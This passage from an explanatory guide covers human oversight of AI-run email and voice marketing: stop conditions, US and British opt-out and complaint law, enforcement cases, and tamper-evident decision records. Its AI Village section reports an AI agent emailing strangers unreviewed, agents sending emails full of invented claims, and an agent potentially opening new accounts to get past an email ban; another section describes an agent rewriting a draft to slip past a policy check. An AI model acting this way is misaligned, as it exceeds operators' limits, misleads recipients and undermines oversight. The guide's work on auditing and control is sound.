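| A named person | "Maria Evans may pause any campaign without asking" | She is on holiday and has no deputy |
| A date | "Since 1 September 2026" | The software has changed since then |
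| A number | "Four pauses last month" | Nobody knows whether four is good or bad |
| A used or tested stop | "We stopped a test campaign on 12 September while the client watched" | The test covered emails but not calls |

Knight would have failed the last condition and probably the first, since it had no procedures for such an incident. Yue was herself the person who would stop the system she was using, but she had apparently never tested the stop on it. Writing an honest answer to the conditions would have taken minutes and exposed a real weakness in both cases.

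The wrong-list example is a harder test. Suppose the agency names the client's marketing director as the person who can stop the campaign, gives the date of the contract, reports one pause this year, and describes a successful test in June. This meets all four conditions, but the director is still unavailable until 13:00, and 1,500 more emails go out after the complaint. The conditions establish that a stop exists, but not that anyone can use it in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires that a person can intervene while it can still change the outcome, but they don't require an answer to show this.

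The simplest fix is to specify the number as the time between the first sign of trouble and the last message sent. This is much harder to misread than a count of stops, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge is ambiguous, because many stops may mean watchful reviewers or a bad system. If the agency's figure is 80 minutes and the system sends 500 emails an hour, about 667 emails would go out in that time, and the client can decide whether that is acceptable. The conditions also don't cover restarting, so a client should ask separately who may restart the system and what they check first.

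Many organisations would struggle to supply such a number. ISACA (2026), a professional body, surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 32% thought they could do it within an hour, in which time the insulation campaign could send up to 500 emails and make up to 75 calls. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some respondents who did not know how quickly they could halt a system may have a colleague who does, but in an emergency the person who notices the problem needs to know.

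Rosenbacke and colleagues have not tested their conditions on real organisations, and they disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for reviewing decisions. They cite 50 older examples of people being able to say no, from football referees to the andon cord, but describe these as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. The conditions also accept an admission that nobody has tested the stop, so they test candour more than safety. An agency that writes "we have never tried to stop it" has given an acceptable answer under these conditions, but its client should not let it send anything until it has tested the stop.

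## What should happen when recipients object?

In the wrong-list example, a recipient was the first to notice the mistake, and she wrote to complain at 10:00. Her complaint helped because it reached someone who could act on it. Many objections go to people who can't, and some never reach the agency.

A recipient who opts out is asking the company to stop contacting her. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the company can comply without investigating. If she complains to the company, she is saying that something went wrong and expects an answer. If she reports the message as spam in her email program, the report goes to her mailbox provider. A complaint to a regulator is evidence that, together with many other complaints, may lead to a penalty.

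| Objection | Who receives it | Who should act | What the recipient can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Usually the agency's software, sometimes the client's staff | The agency stops the messages, and both companies update their lists | No more marketing |
| Complaint to the sender | The client or the agency | Someone at the client who can investigate, and a reviewer if the campaign needs pausing | An answer |
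| Spam report | The mailbox provider | The provider filters the mail, and the agency looks for the cause | Fewer such emails, but no reply |
| Complaint to a regulator | In Britain the ICO, in the United States the FCC or FTC | The regulator, if it sees a pattern | Rarely anything for herself |

A reply can be both an opt-out and an accusation. Suppose a man replies, "You told my mother her loft insulation is poisonous. Take her off your list." If the software files this only as an opt-out, it stops the calls to his mother, but nobody learns that the voice agent is making false health claims to other people. Software that detects opt-outs should therefore also forward any reply that contains an accusation to a person.

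Opt-outs get lost between companies, too. If the homeowner phones the insulation company's office and the receptionist makes a note, the agency's system may call her again the next morning. She has no reason to know that two companies are involved.

### Knowing whom to object to

It is hard to complain about a company without knowing its name. The callers in the Home Improvement Marketing case used names such as "Energy Hub". Green Spark Energy, where Mathew Terry had also been a director, hid its identity in a similar way when selling loft insulation. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), its callers, named Jo, Helen and Ian, identified themselves only as a "local energy advisor". The callers were actually call centre workers abroad playing clips recorded by British-sounding voice actors.

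To spot such calls, the ICO advises listening for pauses before each answer, replies that don't fit an unusual question, and a conversation that always returns to the script. A language model can answer an unusual question, so most of this advice will not help people recognise the insulation company's voice agent, and they will depend more on what the caller tells them.

The duty to name the business is well established. In the United States, FCC rules require callers using an artificial voice to state at the start which business is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number. Commercial emails there must include a postal address. British rules require automated callers to give a name and contact details, and forbid marketing emails that conceal the sender's identity.

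Duties to disclose that the caller or writer is an AI are newer and less complete. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This clearly covers a voice agent but may not cover a single sales email that nobody answers. An email agent that replies to questions looks much more like an interaction. The duty falls on the provider that develops the system, not on the agency that runs it.

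In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, but its September 2026 order on automated calls did not adopt the proposal. Some states have their own rules. Utah requires a business to tell a customer that they are dealing with an AI if the customer clearly asks, and California forbids using an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Britain has no general rule of this kind.

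### Opting out in the United States

Recipients who agreed to automated calls or texts can withdraw their consent. From 2015, the FCC allowed them to do so in any reasonable way. It reasoned that letting companies insist on one method would "materially impair" this right, according to DLA Piper's *FCC TCPA Rule Lets Businesses Designate An Exclusive Opt-out Method* (2026). The FCC wrote the principle into its rules in 2024, but reversed its position on 30 September 2026, effective 25 November.

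Under the new rule, a company may choose one or more of three methods and ignore opt-outs that arrive in any other way. National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) lists them:

- an automated option during the call, by voice or key press
- a reply to a text with "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe"
- a website or phone number that the company provides for opt-outs.

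The company must state its chosen opt-out method clearly in every call or text. A text only has to mention one of the seven opt-out words, but the software must accept them all. A company that doesn't choose a method must still honour opt-outs made by any reasonable means.

The same order settled which messages an opt-out covers. Under the 2024 rules, a single "stop" would have ended every automated call and text that needed consent. Banks and consumer groups objected that someone who opted out of payment reminders could also lose fraud alerts. The FCC postponed this "revoke all" requirement twice, most recently to 31 January 2027, and has now replaced it. An opt-out from an informational message may apply only to that category of message, while an opt-out from a sales message ends all automated sales calls and texts from that company.

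The insulation company therefore can't treat a refusal of loft insulation as permission to call about solar panels. National Law Review's *FCC Adopts TCPA Opt-Out Changes for Retailers and Consumer Brands* (2026) warns that a refusal still applies if the company uses a different department or messaging supplier, or calls a message informational when it contains an offer. A survey reminder that mentions a discount on cavity wall insulation may well count as marketing.

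AI sales calls have an additional rule. According to Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), telemarketing calls with an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, must still provide an automated opt-out during the call. When a recipient uses it, the system must add their number to the do-not-call list and hang up. A voice agent should not respond to "take me off your list" with another sales question.

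For other opt-outs, the company must act within a reasonable time, and no later than ten business days. The CAN-SPAM Act sets the same limit for commercial emails. This is a long time for an automated campaign. If the insulation company sends its three follow-up emails three days apart, all of them can arrive after the homeowner unsubscribes and still be within the limit. The FCC is considering a limit of seven business days for calls and texts, since automated opt-outs should be quicker to process. The agency running the campaign shouldn't need even that long, because its software can add an address to a list in seconds.

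### "Don't text me anymore"

The FCC changed its mind partly because of a dispute about people who don't reply with the word "stop". The law firm Steptoe calls some of them "opt-out evaders" and says they deliberately write replies that automatic systems will misread, such as "I would appreciate it if you don't text me anymore", then sue over the texts that follow. Damages of $500 to $1,500 per text make the motive plausible. An industry group made the same accusation to the FCC. Law360's *How FCC Robocall Rules Reshape TCPA Opt-Out Compliance* also mentions people who claimed to have opted out through a website's chatbot or by writing to a company's headquarters.

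One such case reached a federal court in California in May 2026. In *Juarez v. BJ Acquisition*, the recipient claimed he had replied to the company's texts "with a stop instruction" and that the texts continued. The company produced his reply, "Don't text me anymore", and pointed out that it had invited him to text STOP. The judge refused to dismiss the case because he could not consider the message at that stage, but he found "ample and persuasive support" for the company's position and suggested that it ask for an early judgment or for sanctions against the recipient.

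The judge was particularly concerned that the recipient had left the wording of his reply out of his claim. The wording is little evidence of his motives, because someone who has never heard of the TCPA might also write "Don't text me anymore". Companies can argue more convincingly that simple software has limits. A program that looks for the word "stop" anywhere in a reply would unsubscribe a homeowner who asks, "Can you stop by on Tuesday?" Accepting only a short list of exact replies avoids that mistake but misses people who object in full sentences.

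This argument is much weaker for a company that uses a language model to read replies. A model that can answer questions about loft insulation can recognise "Don't text me anymore" as a refusal. It will occasionally misclassify an unclear reply, but if the agency treats that reply as an opt-out, it loses only one doubtful prospect.

Consumer groups did not oppose exclusive methods altogether. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft of the September order, records that the National Consumer Law Center accepted them if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. Such methods also have advantages for recipients, since requests that staff have to process by hand may take longer or get lost. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) described the automatic opt-out as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls without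 a lawsuit or a regulator.

The dispute will continue under the new rule. National Law Review's *FCC Revises TCPA Opt-Out Rules* (2026) expects future cases to depend on whether the company disclosed its method properly. It adds that some states have stricter rules, and that many contracts with texting suppliers include industry principles calling for senders to act on plain-language opt-outs. The FCC also kept its separate rule requiring telemarketers to maintain their own do-not-call lists, and a recipient could argue that "never call me again" is a valid request under that rule. After *McLaughlin*, a judge might also decide that the Act itself lets people withdraw consent by any reasonable means, regardless of the FCC's current position. The agency would therefore be unwise to ignore a clear refusal just because it came in the wrong form.

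### Complaints procedures in Britain

British data protection law gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing. When someone objects, the company must stop using her personal data for that purpose, and it can't argue that its own interests outweigh hers.

Since 19 June 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also required *controllers*, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, to handle complaints about that use. A controller must make complaining easy, for example by providing an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. It must also look into the complaint without undue delay and tell the person the outcome.

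The insulation company will usually be a data controller, while the agency may only be handling data on its behalf. A homeowner who asks the agency where it got her number may be making a complaint that the insulation company has to answer, so the agency needs to pass it on promptly. The procedure covers questions about personal data, but not every grievance about a wrong price or a rude voice agent.

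The 30-day limit for acknowledging a complaint is far too slow as a safeguard. In 21 working days, the campaign sends 84,000 emails and places 12,600 calls. Someone should read each complaint on the day it arrives to see whether it describes a fault that is still affecting other people.

### Stops from outside

If the agency does nothing, a mailbox provider or phone company may stop the messages itself.

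Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that Gmail users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. If half of the insulation campaign's 4,000 daily emails reach Gmail inboxes, two spam reports a day put the campaign at 0.1% and six put it at 0.3%. A large sender at or above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Google also expects large senders to honour one-click unsubscribe requests within two days, while American law allows ten business days.

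A spam report is a poor substitute for an opt-out because Gmail doesn't name the people who reported an email, so the agency can't remove them from its list. It can only look for a cause, such as a bad list or a misleading subject line. If unsubscribing is easy, some people who would have reported the email will opt out instead, and the agency can remove them.

Phone companies have their own reasons to refuse a customer. In the United States, companies that carry voice calls must register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they avoid carrying unlawful calls. The FCC (2026) has removed companies from the database, which shuts them out of American phone networks. A company that keeps serving one bad caller therefore risks losing its whole phone business. FCC chairman Carr (2026) still complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that some companies that put calls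 onto the network do too little to vet their customers.

These stops are crude. Spam filters triggered by the agency's sales emails can also catch the client's booking confirmations if both come from the same domain. A phone company that refuses to issue more numbers may only send the caller to a competitor, and Terry and his colleague were planning to switch to one. Blocking a number doesn't help much either. One person told the ICO that a caller changed the last four digits every time they blocked it.

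### What complaint counts can show

An agency that hears few complaints may conclude that recipients don't mind its messages. Two of the ICO's cases show how unsafe that is.

| Company | Automated calls | Complaints | Calls per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Improvement Marketing | 2,449,380 | 274 | about 8,900 |
| Green Spark Energy | 9,587,050 | 497 | about 19,300 |

Both campaigns were unlawful, and the ICO fined Green Spark £250,000. Green Spark drew less than half as many complaints per call as the other campaign, but its conduct was no better. The ICO's *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025) describes recordings that used misleading statements to pressure homeowners, including the claim that their existing insulation was likely to cause serious health problems.

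The number of complaints depends on how many calls were objectionable and how many recipients reported them, and a count alone can't separate the two. To complain to the ICO about an automated call, a recipient has to realise that it was automated, know that the ICO exists, and think it worth filling in a form. Many of the calls also probably went unanswered. A single complaint, meanwhile, may concern a caller who rang several times a day.

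The agency could break the law with every one of the insulation campaign's AI calls for a month and quite possibly hear nothing from a regulator. Suppose recipients complained as rarely as Home Improvement Marketing's did. The 12,600 calls in a 21-day month would then produce 1.4 complaints on average. If people complain independently of each other, the chance of no complaints is *e*^(−1.4), or about 24%. At Green Spark's complaint rate, it is about 52%.

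Even these rates may be higher than is typical of unlawful campaigns. The ICO investigated both companies as part of an operation that analysed complaint trends, so it was less likely to notice a company whose calls drew hardly any complaints.

Complaint rates from different sources aren't comparable either. Google's upper limit of 0.3% is one spam report for every 333 emails, about 27 times the rate at which people complained about Home Improvement Marketing's calls. Reporting an email takes one click, so the difference doesn't mean that unlawful calls annoy people less than sales emails.

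Counts are more useful for comparing a campaign with its own past results. If the agency normally gets 20 opt-outs a day and gets 60 on Tuesday, 45 of them from people on a list it loaded that morning, it should suspect the list. The agency can learn even more from what people write. If three homeowners mention the same expired discount, it knows what is wrong and can tell without statistics that other recipients probably got the same offer.

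Some complaints will be mistaken. A homeowner may have forgotten that she agreed to calls two years ago, so the agency should check its consent records before it assumes a breach. It should stop calling her either way, because she no longer wants the calls.

### When complaints show what a company knew

A company that receives a complaint can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. In the United States, that knowledge can triple the damages it pays under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA).

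*Krakauer v. Dish Network* shows how expensive it can be to keep calling people who have objected. Thomas Krakauer had been on the national Do Not Call Registry since 2003. In 2009 he complained to Dish, a satellite television company, about a call from one of its dealers, Satellite Systems Network. The dealer called him again, and he sued Dish on behalf of everyone on the registry whom the dealer had called repeatedly. A jury found Dish responsible for 51,119 calls made in 2010 and 2011 and awarded $400 for each, or about $20.4 million.

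The trial judge then found that the violations were wilful and tripled the award to about $61.3 million. The increase was $41 million, or $800 per call, and it was imposed because Dish had ignored what it knew. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2019. Dish knew that the dealer had broken telemarketing rules before, and in 2009 it had promised the attorneys general of 46 states that it would supervise its dealers' telemarketing. Yet it treated complaints mainly as problems with the people who complained, and did not seriously examine what the dealer was doing. Allstate, by contrast, acted once it learned of the calls to Hossfeld.

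The federal government and four states sued Dish separately over tens of millions of calls by Dish and its dealers. Knowledge mattered here too, because the government can collect civil penalties only if the company knew it was breaking the rules or the circumstances implied that it did. One claim relied on a rule against substantially helping a telemarketer while knowing about its violations or deliberately avoiding finding out. A client that tells its agency not to forward complaints would therefore be taking a serious risk.

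In 2017 the trial judge ordered Dish to pay $280 million. In 2020 the appeals court largely upheld the finding of liability but told the judge to recalculate the penalty, because she had based it on what the company could afford instead of the harm Dish had done. Dish settled later that year for $210 million.

Dish had mishandled its complaints, but the people behind Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys made plans to get around theirs. In six months, the company made 575,000 calls to numbers on the Telephone Preference Service, the British register of people who don't want sales calls. Its callers said they were from a "community protection project". One person wrote to the ICO, "I am a vulnerable pensioner… please stop."

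The ICO found WhatsApp messages between a director, Thomas Vickrage, and an overseas call centre (*Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people*, 2026). One message reads "Yeah but new company no complaints." In another, the sender asks whether the plan is to "use TPS data until we get pinged and then close and repeat". The ICO fined Thermotech £240,000. It fined Jacksons Marketing, whose activities it suspected Vickrage of directing, £130,000 for more than 230,000 calls to TPS numbers.

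The plan depended on complaints staying attached to a company's name. A new company starts with none, even if it has the same director, call centre and script, so a regulator that counts complaints only by company will miss the earlier ones. An agency that moves to a fresh domain whenever Gmail begins filtering its mail does something similar on a smaller scale. A client choosing an agency should ask about complaints against its earlier companies and domains as well as its current ones.

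### The AI Village emails

In December 2025, an operator changed how it ran its system because recipients objected, without a regulator's help. AI Village is a project of Sage, a nonprofit, in which several AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, work towards a shared goal in public. The goal for Christmas Day was to "do random acts of kindness", and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers.

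One of them was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded to the unsolicited email with a furious public post. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) traced how the email had reached Pike. The project publishes a replay of what its agents do, and Willison noticed that the web page loaded what looked like full transcripts. He saved them and had an AI coding agent search for Pike's name and arrange the relevant entries in order.

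The entries showed that the agent had found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code. At 18:37 UTC it reported that it had typed the address. It filled in the subject and text over several short sessions. By 18:43 it had sent the email, which no person had reviewed, and checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. It had already thanked two other programmers that day.

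The email named the project and disclosed that an AI had written it, but it was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Willison saw comments from people angry with Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. An operator that discloses its use of AI should therefore make its own name at least as prominent as the model's.

Sage already had a warning. In November it reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and that most contained factual errors or invented claims. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so many emails presumably reached nobody who could object. Sage let the agents keep emailing strangers until Pike and others complained in public.

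Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, then replied to Willison that Sage had changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but accepted that Sage should probably have made the change sooner. He also defended the experiment, and Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* as saying that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

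Like Summer Yue's instruction, the new one works only as long as the model follows it. Willison first thought that Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted web browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere. To block the emails reliably, Sage would have to restrict the browser as well.

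## What should the record contain, and who should keep it?

Willison could trace minute by minute how AI Village's agent came to email Rob Pike because the project had kept transcripts of the agent's actions. But people at Sage chose to let the agent email strangers, and such transcripts would not normally include their reasons.

Such transcripts log what software did, whereas a decision record states who made a choice and why. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) similarly distinguishes *activity journals*, which cover an agent's actions and the tools it used, from *decision journals*, which cover the context, the policy that applied, the inputs, and any human approval or override.

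Their sample entries, offered as an illustration and not as a test, come from an email agent that stops to wait for a person. The agent stopped because a rule required the person who requested the email to approve it after it was generated. The entries show that rule and which model wrote the email. An investigator would learn that the software asked for approval, and might wonder why the same person both requests and approves, but she would not learn what the approver looked at or for how long. The sample also contains a language model's reason for concluding that the rule applied. The model generated that reason just as it generated the email, so it is a clue to what happened and may be wrong.

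Software can keep a log on its own, but people have to fill in fields in a decision record while other work is waiting, and they will do it badly if there are many fields. The software should therefore fill in everything it can.

### Reviews, pauses and complaints

The insulation agency needs entries for at least three kinds of event.

| Entry | The software fills in | A person fills in |
|---|---|---|
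| Review | The item and the exact version on the screen, the reviewer's login, the times she opened it and decided | Approval or rejection, and the reason |
| Pause | The login and time, the scope, the messages already sent, the messages still with the mail or phone supplier | What triggered the pause, who approved the restart, and what they checked |
| Complaint | The time it arrived, the time somebody first opened it, a link to the message it concerns | The action taken, who closed it and when, and what the recipient was told |

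The record should identify the exact version approved, because lists, templates and instructions keep changing under the same name. An entry that reads "Approved the October template" is nearly useless if the template had four versions that month. The record should also include the time spent on the review, which shows whether a careful review was possible but not whether one took place, since a draft can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

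Reasons take longer to record than any other field. If reviewers approve 120 risky emails a day and spend ten seconds explaining each approval, they lose 20 minutes, and most of the explanations will soon read "OK". It is probably better to ask for a written reason only when a reviewer rejects an email, because somebody then has to fix it. For approvals, reviewers can tick what they checked, such as the price or the opt-out lists.

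A pause and its restart should share one entry, so that anyone reading the record can see when a restart has no name beside it. A complaint entry should show both when the agency closed the case and when it fixed the fault behind the complaint, because the agency can stop all messages to the woman who complained and close her case while the fault continues to affect other people.

### The wrong-list day in writing

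Suppose the agency loaded the opt-out file by mistake on a Tuesday, and the phone numbers came from the same file. The record might read as follows. The four-character codes are *fingerprints*, which software calculates from a file's contents. A file's fingerprint changes if anybody alters the file. Real fingerprints are much longer.

| Time | Kind | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:10 | Review | Maria Evans approves the contact list "October surveys", fingerprint 4C9A, after 25 minutes. Checked: both opt-out lists, 40 consent records. |
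| Tuesday 09:00 | Log | Login "jlowe" uploads "October surveys final", fingerprint E207. Sending begins. |
| 10:00 | Complaint | An email arrives in the shared inbox: "I asked you to stop in June." It concerns message 412, sent at 09:49. |
| 10:06 | Complaint | Maria Evans opens it. |
| 10:20 | Pause | Maria Evans pauses all emails and calls for the client. Trigger: the sender and nine other people from the list are on the opt-out list. Already sent: 667 emails, 100 calls. |
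| 10:24 | Pause | Maria Evans confirms that the mail server's count has stopped rising and no calls are active. |
| 11:50 | Pause | Peter Walsh, campaign manager, approves the restart. Ruth Hill has checked that the loaded file is 4C9A and that nobody from E207 will get a follow-up. |
| 15:30 | Complaint | Ruth Hill closes it after apologising to the sender and explaining the mistake. |

According to the log, the list was loaded using a login that belongs to Jack Lowe, an assistant at the agency. If two assistants share that login, the investigator has to ask both of them who loaded the list.

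Nobody approved the list that the system used. Maria approved file 4C9A, but the system sent messages to the people listed in file E207. Without the file fingerprints, the record would show only that she had approved a list called "October surveys" the evening before, and she would probably take the blame for a file she never saw. The entries also show that the software accepted a list without checking that anyone had approved it. Somebody chose that setting, and unless the agency also records changes to settings, the investigator may never find out who.

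As far as the entries show, nobody at the agency knew of a problem at 10:00. The complaint was in the inbox, but no one opened it until 10:06. The record should include both when a complaint arrives and when someone opens it, because a lawyer for the recipients might argue that a company has notice of a complaint once it reaches the address the company gave out for complaints. Maria knew at 10:06 that one person was angry, and by 10:20 she knew that the list was wrong. About 117 emails went out between those times. The entries can't rule out that Jack noticed his mistake at 09:30 and kept quiet.

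Peter Walsh allowed the restart, relying on Ruth Hill's check. If people from the wrong list receive a follow-up the next week, the investigator knows whose check to examine and what it was supposed to cover.

Nothing here explains why Jack chose that file. He may have been careless, or someone may have saved the opt-out list under a misleading name, so the investigator will have to ask him.

### Five tests for a record

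Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true of an AI agent before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict about something it did. They define *accountability* as the ability to determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible. A system is *auditable* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and *auditing* means examining that evidence. Their central claim is that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable.

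They divide the auditor's verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence resists alteration. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the wrong-list record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log notes an upload but not which file |
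| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The record includes the restart but not the check before it |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Nothing connects the file sent to the file approved |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Two assistants share a login |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The campaign manager can edit the entries |

Each dimension has its own measures. Two measures of action recoverability are the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields preserved for each action. A log that listed all 4,000 emails a system sent but omitted their text would score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

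Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect because a record of every message sent can seem complete and still mislead. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the first draft passed the check or the agent rewrote it to get around the check.

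An auditor who checks a record against a policy may find that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it logged. For example, if the rule is "send only to an approved list", fingerprints let an auditor see that the agency broke it on Tuesday. Without them, the agency could store every email for five years and still be unable to show that it had followed the rule on any day.

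The result covers only rules that a program can check. To check a rule like "Don't pressure elderly homeowners," an auditor would have to read or listen to the messages.

Nian and colleagues consider all five dimensions necessary. That may be too strict for everyday purposes, since an unprotected inbox is enough to show when a complaint arrived if nobody disputes the time. They let each operator set its own thresholds but give no guidance on what those should be.

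They support their position with three sets of measurements:

- A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.
- A program that inspects each action before the agent carries it out added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 actions. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It also produced a signed record as it went.
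- When several AI agents had written a text together and the ordinary logs were missing, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of the text. In a harsher test without any agent identifiers, the figure was 22% to 24%.

The second result is the most useful for outreach. At 8.3 milliseconds each, checking and recording 4,000 emails a day would take about 33 seconds of computing, so an agency can't plausibly argue that good records would slow it down. False alarms would take more time. If the 1.2% rate carried over, the program would wrongly hold back 48 emails a day, and at three minutes each, the reviewers would spend almost two and a half of their fourteen hours releasing them.

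The other results are weaker support. The scan found security holes, and the inference that a project with security holes is probably missing records too is reasonable but indirect. If the score in the harsher recovery test simply counts correct names, guessing among the four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the rival methods did much worse than that. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and have not fully audited any working system.

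### How chained hashes reveal tampering

Most agent systems would do badly on evidence integrity. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records against undetected changes. The usual method for doing this is decades old.

1. The software writes an entry and puts it through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. For a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The fingerprints in the table are codes of this kind.
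2. The software writes the next entry, attaches the previous code, and hashes the two together. If *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the nth entry, the new code is *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).
3. It repeats this for every entry, so each code depends on all the entries before it.
4. To check the record, an auditor recalculates the codes from the first entry onwards and compares them with the stored ones.

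Suppose Peter Walsh later changes the time of the pause from 10:20 to 10:06 to make the agency look quicker. The code for that entry changes and no longer matches the one attached to the 10:24 entry, so the auditor knows which part of the record to check.

But if Peter can rewrite the whole file, he can also recalculate every later code in a fraction of a second. The auditor therefore needs at least one code that Peter could not alter. The agency could email the latest code to the client every evening. If Peter changes Tuesday's entries on Wednesday, the recalculated code for Tuesday evening will differ from the one in the client's inbox.

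A *digital signature* does a similar job. The software signs the code with a secret key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. This protects the record from Peter only if he can't get the secret key. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a record that people can only add to, a chain of hashes, and signed entries.

An unbroken chain doesn't prove that the entries are true. If Maria ticks "checked both opt-out lists" without checking them, the chain preserves her false statement. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, a clock that runs ten minutes slow, or a colleague using Maria's login. Peter could change Tuesday's entries on Tuesday afternoon, before the evening code goes to the client. If he deletes the file, the client's copy of the code proves that a record existed but can't be used to restore the record.

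The outreach system must not be able to edit its own record, because whatever made it misbehave could then also change the evidence. People whose decisions are in the record shouldn't be able to edit it either. The agency has to create most of the entries, since the events involve its own staff and software, but it can send them to a separate account that accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones. Anyone who makes a mistake adds a correction and leaves the original in place.

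The client should have its own copy of the record or its own login to it. An agency can go out of business, as Mathew Terry's companies did, or fall out with its client and stop answering emails. The calling software supplier's log is no substitute, because an agency that changes software may lose access to its old account.

### What American law requires for calls

The most detailed legal requirements are in the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is separate from the TCPA. In 2024 the FTC rewrote the rule's record-keeping provisions for the first time since 1995. *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) explains that investigators often struggled to find out who was behind a campaign. They had to trace calls from one phone company to the next, and by the time they found the right one, it had sometimes deleted its records. Even complete call records revealed too little about what the callers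 had said.

Telemarketers and *sellers*, the rule's word for clients, must now keep most records for five years instead of two. The current text, in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, requires the following for each call:

- the telemarketer, the seller and the product
- both phone numbers, the time to the nearest second and the duration
- the script and any recorded message
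- the number and name shown to the recipient, with proof that the caller was entitled to use them
- what became of the call, including where it went if somebody transferred it.

All times in the record must be in Coordinated Universal Time. A call placed in Chicago at 10:20 on a summer morning therefore appears as 15:20, so an investigator comparing it with an email log in local time has to allow for the five-hour difference.

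The seller or telemarketer must also record each request not to be called, including the person's name and number, the date, and the product offered. A consent record must include copies of the request as the person saw it and of what they agreed to. The FTC warns that an internet address and a time, which are all that many companies had kept, are not enough to prove that someone ticked a box on a website. The agency accepts a screenshot that accurately shows what the person saw and submitted, and it expects written consent to automated calls to include the seller's legal name. A list seller that can give the insulation company only times and internet addresses therefore has no usable proof of consent for the numbers it sells.

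Almost everything on these lists belongs in a log. The rule doesn't require a record of who approved the script, how long they spent on it, or who could have stopped the calls. The script is also less informative than it used to be. When the FTC consulted on the changes, an industry group objected that good telemarketers depart from their scripts or don't use one. A language model departs from its script on every call, so an agency could keep all the required records and still have no record of a false promise about heating bills. Such an agency would be wise to keep recordings or transcripts for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, although the FTC decided against requiring a recording of every call.

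Failure to keep a complete and accurate record is a violation in itself. The satellite radio company Sirius XM asked the FTC to count violations by type of record, which would have made a month of call records in the wrong format a single violation. The FTC refused because there are so few types that companies would have had little reason to comply. For the insulation campaign, a month of call times in the wrong time zone would mean 12,600 defective records. A company can escape liability for mistakes in its call records if it can document its procedures, training and monitoring, if the mistake was temporary and inadvertent, and if it corrected the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Of the records covered by the rule, the documents on procedures, training and monitoring are the closest to a decision record.

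The seller and the telemarketer may divide the recordkeeping by written agreement, so that neither has to duplicate the other's records. If the telemarketer takes on the recordkeeping, the seller must have procedures to ensure that the telemarketer does it, and must retain access to the records. If the agreement is missing or unclear, both are responsible for keeping all the records. Consumer groups had wanted both to keep records in every case, because a seller could hand the duty to a call centre abroad that American investigators can't reach. The FTC added the access requirement as a compromise. If either business closes, its principal, usually the owner, must continue to keep the records.

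The rule covers phone calls but not emails. Its record-keeping duties don't apply to most calls to businesses, or to calls where the customer doesn't buy or pay anything until after a face-to-face sales presentation. The insulation campaign books home surveys, so it may well be exempt if the surveyor makes the sale in person. It would lose the exemption if the voice agent took a deposit by phone.

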